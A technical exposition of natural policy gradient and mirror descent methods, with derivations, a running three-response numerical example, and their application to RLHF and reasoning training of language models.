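# Natural policy gradient methods with general function approximation: convergence and use in language model alignment

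## Background: policies, policy gradients and language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, which are numerical scores for what it did, instead of from examples of the right answer. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Policy gradient methods start with a policy and change its parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the expected reward. The natural policy gradient is one of these methods, but unlike the plain version, it measures a step by how much the policy's behaviour changes. Researchers developed these methods for control problems and games. Developers of language models now use closely related methods to train models on human preferences, meaning people's judgements about which of two responses is better.

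For several kinds of policy, theorems establish whether improving the policy in small steps leads to the best policy and how many steps it takes. It is less clear whether these results carry over to language models, which are already pretrained when reinforcement learning begins and often learn from a reward that is only an estimate of what people want. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, observe that most existing guarantees either require a uniform starting policy, which ignores pretraining, or cannot rule out poor results from a good pretrained model.

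### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is its policy. The agent receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a distribution ρ. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t.

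The definitions that follow are those of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. The value of a state is the discounted reward that the policy collects on average from there onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\ \big|\ s_0=s\,\big].$$

Rewards are at most 1, so values are at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Many convergence rates include powers of this factor.

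The Q-value is the same quantity with the first action fixed, after which the policy takes over:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero. The visitation distribution, finally, is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state:

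$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s\,|\,\pi,\ s_0\sim\rho).$$

Changing a policy also changes the states it visits, so data gathered under the old policy may contain little information about the states the new one visits. This causes much of the difficulty in the theory of policy gradient methods.

The goal is to maximise V^π(ρ), the value averaged over starting states. "The best policy" is well defined because a theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus guarantees that one policy is best from every starting state. Policies that also use the history can do no better, since some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

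### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability of that response to a prompt x. The model is therefore a policy, and there are two ways to fit it into the setting above.

One can treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the transition simply appends the new token. Or one can treat the whole response as a single action: a prompt arrives, the model answers, a reward follows, and the episode is over. A problem of this second kind, where an action has no influence on the next situation, is a contextual bandit. The objective shrinks to the expected reward

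$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

with μ the distribution of prompts. There is no future to discount, so the factor 1/(1−γ) becomes 1.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for the bandit view because a reward model scores only finished responses, so a partial response has no true reward. In their experiments on dialogue and summarisation, treating the full response as one action preserved performance. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so when the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, the exact gradient is the same whether the action is a token or the full response. The two views differ when an algorithm estimates values for partial responses.

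Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the bandit view as the usual setup for single answers but notes that a conversation of several turns can call for a longer horizon. The full MDP is also needed when a model runs a program and reads the output before continuing, because its actions then determine what comes next.

One small example will serve for all the calculations to come. There is one prompt and there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected reward is

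0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

The advantages are therefore −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The best policy always answers C and gets a reward of 1, but the starting policy answers C with a probability of only 0.1.

### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

Let θ be the parameters of the policy. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in θ that raises the value fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_\rho,\ a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big].$$

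The bandit case shows where the logarithm comes from. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over responses, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting one for the other turns the gradient of a sum into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)\big].$$

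The policy gradient is an average, so it can be estimated from samples. Subtracting from the reward any number that depends only on the prompt leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and the gradient of that sum is zero. The advantage can therefore replace the reward, and algorithms subtract such a baseline to make the estimate less noisy. The general policy gradient theorem contains no derivative of the visitation distribution, even though changing θ changes which states the policy visits.

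Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992) follows directly from the expression above. It samples responses, averages that expression over them, and updates the parameters by θ ← θ + α∇J, where α is the learning rate. PPO and GRPO, the algorithms most familiar from language model training, build on REINFORCE.

Suppose now that the policy has one parameter per response and turns the parameters into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ exp(θ_b). The gradient for a response is then its probability times its advantage. One step with α = 1 does the following to the example:

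| Response | Starting probability | Advantage | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The expected reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.23. C's advantage is almost three times B's, but C gets only a slightly larger update because its advantage is multiplied by its low probability in the gradient.

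That factor also causes the main theoretical difficulty, which is that the objective is not concave in θ, even in this simplest case. If it were concave, its graph would never dip below a straight line between two of its points, and a nearly zero gradient on a bounded region would imply that the objective is close to its maximum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is not concave using three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. At the parameters (0, 0, 0), the policy is uniform and earns 0.6667 on average. At (ln 9, ln 16, ln 25), it earns 0.518. At the midpoint of these parameters, (ln 3, ln 4, ln 5), it earns 0.5917, which is slightly less than 0.5923, the average of the two earlier values, and one such violation is enough to rule out concavity.

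In a bandit, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities, but the softmax that turns parameters into probabilities makes it non-concave in the parameters. With several states, Agarwal and colleagues show, concavity fails even if the parameters are the probabilities themselves. In practice, this creates a plateau. For example, a policy that gives B probability 0.998 and the other two responses 0.001 each earns 0.5, half of what is possible, yet no component of its gradient is larger than 0.0005. Gradient ascent will move away from this point very slowly, although a much better response is available.

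### Three classes of policy

One parameter per action is out of the question for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, for every prompt. Function approximation means representing the policy, or its values, by a limited family of functions that may not contain the exact answer. The policy classes in the literature mostly share one form,

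$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\frac{\exp f_\theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp f_\theta(s,a')},$$

and differ in the score f.

In the tabular softmax class, the score for each state and action is a separate parameter θ_{s,a}. The class contains every policy that gives all actions positive probability in every state, and it can approximate any other policy arbitrarily closely.

In the log-linear class, the score is θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a fixed vector of d features describing action a in state s. Usually d is far smaller than the number of state-action pairs. Huang and colleagues use this class to model training on top of frozen pretrained features. The gradient of the log-probability is the action's feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector in that state.

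In the neural class, the score is the output of a neural network and θ is all of its weights. Language models belong to this class and apply the softmax token by token. The features are no longer fixed, because updating the weights also changes how the network represents prompts and responses.

Restricting the policy class changes what can be proved, because the class may not contain an optimal policy. Suppose B and C have identical features in the running example. A log-linear policy must then give them equal probability, so its expected reward cannot exceed 0.75 however long it trains. The starting policy, which gives B twice the probability of C, would not even be in the class. The sensible aim is then to do as well as the best policy in the class, or as well as some other policy chosen for comparison. Restriction also lets what the policy learns about one response carry over to others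 with similar features. Without this, a model could not improve on prompts it has not seen.

### From human comparisons to a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made policy gradients a standard part of language model training. Later work followed OpenAI's version, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that hired labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores as rewards, in what they describe as a bandit environment.

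The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With the rewards in the running example, people would prefer C to A 73% of the time and C to B 62% of the time. Training picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards, for example, would not change these percentages. This ambiguity is harmless for policy optimisation because advantages do not change either.

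The objective also needs a measure of how far the model has moved. For two distributions p and q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Say that training has moved the example policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence of the new policy from the old one is

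0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 ≈ 0.092.

Swapping the two policies gives 0.085, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order matters. RLHF puts the policy in training first and a fixed reference model π_ref second, usually the model from the supervised stage, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

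The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for changing the policy. The new policy in the example has an expected reward of 0.35. At β = 1 it scores 0.35 − 0.092 = 0.258, which is better than the 0.2 for leaving the policy unchanged. At β = 2 it scores 0.35 − 0.184 = 0.166, which is worse.

The penalty discourages the policy from straying far from the reference, where it can exploit errors in the reward model. It also keeps some of the reference model's variety in the optimal policy. Without the penalty, the policy that maximises reward usually gives one fixed answer to each prompt, which is undesirable in a language model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by always declining to answer.

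Natural policy gradient methods involve a second KL penalty, towards the current policy, which changes during training. In this report, β is the strength of the penalty towards the fixed reference policy, and η is the step size of an update, so the penalty towards the current policy has strength 1/η. Xiong and colleagues instead write η for our β, and Liu and colleagues write τ for it.

### Learned rewards and checked rewards

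Preferences are no longer the main source of reward in some kinds of training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check a response against a known solution or a set of tests and return 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant paradigm for reasoning models. Many training recipes combine verifiable rewards with preferences. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a large run on checked reasoning problems comes before a final stage that mixes such problems with reward models for general preferences. Rubrics are an intermediate approach, in which a language model judges a response against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks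 but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

A preference reward is available for any response, but it comes from noisy judgements. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward from checking the answer is much less noisy, but if every response in a batch is wrong, every reward is 0 and the REINFORCE estimate of the gradient is exactly zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch. This can happen for many batches in a row.

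Much of the recent experimental evidence on policy optimisation comes from mathematics and code, where the reward is close to what people want. This makes it good evidence about the optimiser, but weak evidence about training on preferences. In preference training, the objective includes the reward model's mistakes, so an algorithm can maximise it perfectly and still produce worse responses.

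## The natural policy gradient update

A plain gradient step depends on the choice of parameters as well as on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the policy chooses the good one with probability σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. At θ = 0 this probability is 0.5 and the gradient of the expected reward is 0.25, so a step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability to 0.56. The same policy can also be written as σ(10φ), with θ = 10φ. At φ = 0 the gradient is 2.5, so a step with the same learning rate moves φ by 2.5 and θ by 25, which raises the probability to almost exactly 1.

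The natural gradient measures a step by the change in the model's distribution rather than in its parameters. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) analysed the method for neural networks and other models and suggested that it might remove or lessen the plateaus where training stalls. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) brought it to reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the step

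Write g for the policy gradient ∇V and Δ for the change in the parameters. For small Δ the value rises by about g·Δ. A longer step always promises more, so the problem needs a limit, and the natural choice is a limit on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot|s))\big]\le\delta,$$

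where d is the visitation distribution of the current policy.

For small steps the constraint becomes quadratic. Let ψ(s,a) = ∇ log π_θ(a|s) be the gradient of the log-probability. A Taylor expansion of the KL divergence in one state gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=-\,\mathbb{E}_a[\psi]^{\top}\Delta-\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_a[\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta]\,\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^3).$$

The first term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. For the second term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives ∇² log π = ∇²π/π − ψψᵀ, and the average of ∇²π/π vanishes for the same reason. What remains, after averaging over states, is

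$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\ a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\psi(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)^{\top}\big].$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, and ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (ψ·Δ)², the squared change in the log-probability of an action. The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters for large changes, but both orders give the same matrix for infinitesimal ones. Müller and Montúfar (2022) show this for a wider family of divergences in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*.

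It is simplest to replace the constraint with a penalty of strength 1/η and maximise g·Δ − ΔᵀFΔ/(2η). Setting the derivative to zero gives FΔ = ηg, and so

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,F^{\dagger}\,\nabla V^{\pi_t}(\rho).$$

The solution to the constrained problem has the same direction, with η chosen so that the KL divergence equals δ. TRPO uses this constrained form.

The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse. F has no ordinary inverse if some change in the parameters leaves the policy unchanged. In the softmax policy of the running example, adding the same number to all three logits (the parameters that the softmax turns into probabilities) leaves the probabilities unchanged. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest of the equally good steps. The gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the policy unchanged, so taking the shortest step loses no reward.

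### The same step in any coordinates

In the example with two responses, the Fisher matrix is a single number, 0.25 for θ and 25 for φ. The natural steps with η = 1 are

- for θ: 0.25 / 0.25 = 1;
- for φ: 2.5 / 25 = 0.1, which moves θ by 1.

If J is the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to new parameters φ, the gradient becomes Jᵀg and the Fisher matrix becomes JᵀFJ. The natural step in φ is then J⁻¹F⁻¹g. Multiplying by J converts it back to θ and gives F⁻¹g, the same step as computing it in θ directly. The two updates agree exactly when the change of parameters is linear, and approximately for small steps otherwise.

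Kakade tested this on a controller that has to hold a noisy system at zero, after multiplying the units of one parameter or the other by 10. The natural gradient reached a good score about a thousand times sooner than the plain gradient, but its learning curves still differed between the scalings. Kakade attributed the difference to the way F weights states. That explanation looks wrong, because the share of time a policy spends in a state depends only on the policy, so J still cancels. A likelier cause is the small identity term, about 10⁻³I, that Kakade added to F to keep it invertible, because the effect of adding it depends on the coordinates.

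A policy defines a separate distribution over actions in each state, and the Fisher matrices of these distributions can be combined in several ways. Kakade averaged them, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it, but justified this only heuristically, by noting that the expected reward is an average of the same kind. *Covariant Policy Search* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2003) started instead from the probability distribution over whole paths through the environment. Müller and Montúfar credit Bagnell and Schneider, along with Peters and colleagues, with connecting the two approaches by showing that Kakade's matrix corresponds to the limit of the Fisher matrices for paths as the paths grow longer. They also describe an alternative by Morimura and colleagues, based on the joint distribution of states and actions, which gives a different natural gradient for the same problem.

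For a language model that answers each prompt once, these constructions all give the same matrix because the policy does not influence which prompts arrive. Treating tokens as actions also gives the same matrix. Under the model's own distribution, the log-probability gradients of different tokens in a response are uncorrelated, so the Fisher matrix of the full response is the sum of the contributions from its tokens.

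### A regression in place of a matrix inverse

Suppose one tries to predict the advantage of an action with a linear function of its log-probability gradient, w·ψ(s,a), and chooses w by least squares:

$$w^{\star}\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\ a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(w^{\top}\psi(s,a)-A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a))^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi\psi^{\top}]\,w^{\star}=\mathbb{E}[\psi\,A^{\pi_\theta}].$$

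The matrix on the left is F. The right-hand side is (1−γ)∇V, by the policy gradient theorem. Therefore

$$F^{\dagger}\,\nabla V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,w^{\star},$$

where w* is the shortest solution if there are several. The natural gradient direction is the list of coefficients from this regression. Kakade's original proof has Q-values as the target, which makes no difference, because ψ averages to zero in each state and so any quantity that depends only on the state drops out.

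This is called compatible function approximation, an idea Kakade took from earlier work by Richard Sutton and colleagues. The approximation is compatible with the policy in the sense that the policy gradient remains exact when the fitted values replace the true ones.

Stochastic gradient descent can fit w without forming F, using samples that each consist of a log-probability gradient and an estimated advantage. It stores only vectors as long as θ. Peters and Schaal (2008) built an algorithm on this regression in *Natural Actor-Critic*. Its critic, the component that evaluates the policy, obtains both the natural gradient and the parameters of a value function from the same linear regression. They also showed that several older methods, including the original actor-critic algorithm, were special cases, and they applied the algorithm to a humanoid robot arm.

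When the policy class is restricted, the regression may fit the advantages only approximately. Suppose training can change the policy in the running example only by adding a weight times a feature to the starting logits, where the feature is 1 for A and 2 for both B and C. The average feature is 1.3, so ψ is −0.3 for A and 0.7 for B and C. Least squares gives w = 0.67 and predicts advantages of −0.2, 0.47 and 0.47, while the true ones are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The prediction for B and C is the average of their advantages, weighted by their probabilities, and the update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Müller and Montúfar prove more generally that the natural gradient moves the policy along the projection of the ideal direction onto the directions that the parameters can produce.

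Agarwal and colleagues also study a variant, Q-NPG, which fits the Q-values with uncentred features. For a log-linear policy with features φ(s,a), the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,w,\qquad w\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}\phi(s,a)-Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a))^2\big].$$

For a neural policy, the gradient of the network's output replaces φ. Q-NPG is simpler to estimate because it needs no baseline. Agarwal and colleagues note that the two algorithms make the same change to the policy if the features fit the Q-values exactly. Otherwise they can differ substantially. With the features 1, 2 and 2 above, Q-NPG gives w = 0.21 instead of 0.67, because the same weight has to match the overall level of the rewards as well as the differences between them. With the features 0, 1 and 1, which describe the same policies, Q-NPG gives 0.67. Q-NPG is therefore sensitive to a constant offset in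 the features, unlike the natural policy gradient.

### What the update does to probabilities

For the tabular softmax class, the regression has a perfect solution. The log-probability gradient of action a in state s has 1 − π(a|s) in the position of a and −π(b|s) in the position of every other action b. Using the advantages themselves as weights predicts A(s,a) minus the policy's average advantage, which is zero, so the prediction equals A(s,a). Each logit therefore moves by its advantage times η/(1−γ), and the probabilities follow

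$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_t(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A^{\pi_t}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t(s)},$$

where Z_t(s) is the partition function, the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning, and also a case of mirror descent, a standard method of convex optimisation.

The running example has no discounting, and with η = 1 it becomes:

| Response | Starting probability | Plain change in logit | Natural change in logit | Multiplier before normalising | Probability after natural step |
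|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.538 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.253 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.209 |

The natural gradient step raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.336, compared with 0.23 for the plain step. The KL divergence of the step is 0.064, while the quadratic approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ gives 0.055, so the approximation is already a little low for a step of this size.

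Comparing the two methods at a step size of 1 exaggerates the natural gradient's advantage, because its step changes the policy much more. A plain gradient step with the same KL divergence needs a learning rate of about 3.6, and gives probabilities of 0.525, 0.309 and 0.166 and an expected reward of 0.320. The natural step's expected reward is still slightly higher at equal KL divergence.

The gap widens when the best response is rare. The plain gradient multiplies each advantage by the probability of its response. The Fisher matrix is an average over the policy's responses, so it contains the same factor, and multiplying by its inverse cancels that factor. The earlier policy gave B probability 0.998 and A and C 0.001 each. Starting from that policy, each natural step with η = 1 raises C's logit by 0.5 relative to B's, and C becomes more likely than B after 14 steps. The plain gradient with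 a learning rate of 1 takes more than a thousand steps.

The plain gradient can also be largest for the wrong response. If the running example began with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the plain gradient would be 0.081 for B and 0.041 for C, and a very long step would put nearly all the probability on B. Kakade proved that for log-linear policies an infinitely long natural step picks the action with the highest fitted value, whereas a plain step is only guaranteed to pick one that is better than average.

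With several states, the plain gradient also weights each state by the share of time spent there, and for tabular softmax the natural gradient cancels this weight too. Kakade showed the effect in a two-state example where staying in the first state earns a reward of 1 and staying in the second earns 2. The agent initially spent 80% of its time in the first state. Under plain gradient ascent, it quickly learned to stay there, which left fewer visits to the second state to learn from. The share of time spent in the second state fell as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed at 1 for a very long time. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner, although the plain gradient produced higher reward at the very start.

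These calculations use exact advantages, but in practice advantages have to be estimated from samples. A response with probability 0.001 is missing from most batches of a few hundred samples, which leaves no advantage estimate to use in the exponential. When the response does appear, cancelling its small probability also magnifies the noise in its estimated advantage. Because the update multiplies the current probability, a response with probability zero stays at zero.

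The multiplicative rule holds approximately outside the tabular class. Kakade showed that, to first order in η, the natural step multiplies each action's probability by one plus η times its fitted value, whatever the form of the policy. The step's effect on rare responses therefore depends on how well the regression fits them.

### Approximating the Fisher matrix

For a model with 7 billion parameters, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 100 exabytes, and the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its dimension. Every practical version of the natural gradient for neural networks is therefore an approximation.

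The conjugate gradient method solves FΔ = g using only products of F with a vector. Each product is an average that never requires the matrix itself:

$$Fv=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\,(\psi^{\top}v)\big].$$

One takes the inner product of v with each sample's ψ and sums the ψ vectors with those weights. TRPO computes its direction this way. The method needs only modest memory, but each product requires further passes through the network. Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* that the solution is also imprecise enough that practitioners usually add a search over step lengths that checks the KL divergence directly. Approximations that need less computation keep only the diagonal of F, or treat each layer separately and represent its block by two much smaller matrices, as K-FAC does.

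Nearly all of these methods add damping, replacing F with F + λI for a small λ. When a policy becomes almost deterministic, its log-probability gradients shrink and F becomes nearly singular, so without damping, small errors in g produce very large steps. But damping partly undoes the cancellation described above. For the policy that answers B with probability 0.998, the relevant eigenvalue of F is 0.001. With λ = 0.001, C's logit rises by 0.25 per step instead of 0.5, and with λ = 0.1 it rises by 0.005.

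Huo and colleagues go as far as replacing F by a single outer product plus damping, λI + ψψᵀ. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a matrix directly:

$$(\lambda I+\psi\psi^{\top})^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac{\psi\psi^{\top}}{\lambda+\|\psi\|^2}\Big).$$

The computation per sample is proportional to the number of parameters, as it is for an ordinary gradient. However, the policy gradient from a single sample is Aψ, which the formula turns into Aψ/(λ + ‖ψ‖²), so the update has the same direction as REINFORCE but a different length. Huo and colleagues used a faster variant in most of their experiments, replacing ψ in the matrix with its average over a batch of 1,000. Since ψ averages to zero under the policy, the batch average is small for a large batch, and the update is close to the plain gradient divided by λ.

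The experiments covered nine control tasks, with five random seeds each. The method had the highest average final return in five of the six simulated robotics tasks. On Half Cheetah it reached 2,936, compared with 1,766 for conjugate gradient. On Humanoid its lead over plain stochastic gradient descent, 4,625 to 4,539, was well within the variation between seeds. On Pendulum, conjugate gradient did far better than the method. Given the algebra, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the geometry of the policy and how much from the length of the steps. None of the tasks involved a language model.

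### Natural gradients for language models

The size of language models adds to these difficulties. REBEL avoids F altogether by regressing on differences in reward. Two methods from late 2025 keep some of the information in F while remaining practical for language models.

Abrahamsen (2025), in *ISOPO*, normalises the gradient of each response before multiplying it by the advantage. In layer l, the update is

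$$u_l=\sum_{y}\frac{A(x,y)}{\sqrt{\|v_y\|_F^2+\mathrm{reg}_l}}\;v_y,\qquad v_y=\nabla_{\theta_l}\log\pi_\theta(y|x),\quad \|v\|_F^2=v^{\top}Fv.$$

The norm ‖v‖_F measures how much KL divergence a step along v would cause, so dividing by it caps how far a single response can move the policy. The term reg_l keeps the denominator away from zero. The algorithm estimates the norm by comparing v with gradients from a sample of token positions, treating positions as uncorrelated. It does all of this in one backward pass, with little more computation than REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, take several gradient steps on each batch and clip them to limit the change in the policy.

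This rescaling does not closely approximate the natural gradient. It changes the length of each response's gradient, but a response that appears once in a thousand samples still contributes only that often. In the running example, the natural step raises C's logit twice as much as B's, with both measured relative to A's. This ratio is 1.1 for the plain gradient and 1.04 for the formula above when it is applied without regularisation and averaged over the policy's responses.

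A second variant is closer. It stacks the gradients of the m responses in a small batch as the rows of a matrix J and sets

$$v=J^{\top}(JJ^{\top}+cI)^{-1}A,$$

where A is the list of advantages and c is a damping constant. The same vector equals (JᵀJ + cI)⁻¹JᵀA, which is the damped least-squares solution for predicting the advantages from the log-probability gradients. This is compatible function approximation again, one layer at a time, except that the matrix to invert has m rows instead of one for each parameter. Its accuracy depends on how well m responses represent everything the model might say.

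In small experiments, Abrahamsen trained Qwen-3 0.6B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Normalising by the Fisher norm and by ordinary length both raised the validation score after 50 steps, but only the Fisher norm reduced the KL divergence from the initial policy, as we would expect if it measures change in the policy. The main comparison of validation scores is weaker evidence because it used a different rescaling and plotted the best of three runs for REINFORCE and GRPO and the best of two for ISOPO.

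The other method uses F to predict which updates will be harmful and does not transform the gradient. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, call it Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO). For each token in a batch, CAPO computes the step Δ that this token alone would produce and estimates two quantities: the KL divergence ½ΔᵀFΔ and the change in the objective, including its second-order term. If either falls outside set thresholds, CAPO excludes the token from the update. K-FAC would need too much memory at this scale, so the estimates cover only the model's last layer. Even for that layer, the full matrix would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, but CAPO needs only the scalar ΔᵀFΔ, which it can compute from sparse vectors.

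Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with a learning rate five times higher and batches twelve times smaller than in a standard GRPO setup. Under these settings, GRPO, its variant Dr.GRPO, and REINFORCE all learned quickly and then collapsed below the original model's accuracy. CAPO did not collapse, and it needed 30 times fewer sampled responses than standard GRPO on MATH and 9 times fewer on the average of eight test benchmarks. It rejected about 8% of tokens at the peak and less than 2% for most of training.

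The comparison with standard GRPO combines two changes, the aggressive settings and the curvature estimates. The aggressive settings made every method faster before it failed. The curvature estimates added stability, and they also prevented collapse when added to Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE. Melo and colleagues also prove that each update improves the policy if the thresholds are suitable, but the theorem assumes the true changes in the policy and the objective, while the algorithm uses only estimates from the last layer. The thresholds may need tuning for each new model and task, and Melo and colleagues describe the scale of their experiments as academic.

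## Limiting each step by KL divergence: mirror descent, trust regions and clipping

The natural policy gradient limits the KL divergence of each step using a quadratic approximation in the parameters. An alternative is to choose the new probabilities directly and penalize their exact KL divergence from the current policy. This version is easier to analyse, and PPO and GRPO can be understood as rough approximations of it.

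### Policy mirror descent

Policy mirror descent chooses the new policy by solving a small problem in every state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|s)=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\}.$$

For a language model that answers each prompt once, the state is the prompt and Q is the reward. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)},\qquad Z_t(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}.$$

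To check this, take logarithms, which gives r = (log(π_{t+1}/π_t) + log Z_t)/η, and substitute this for the reward in the problem above. For any candidate p, the objective becomes

$$\frac1\eta\log Z_t(x)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only at p = π_{t+1}.

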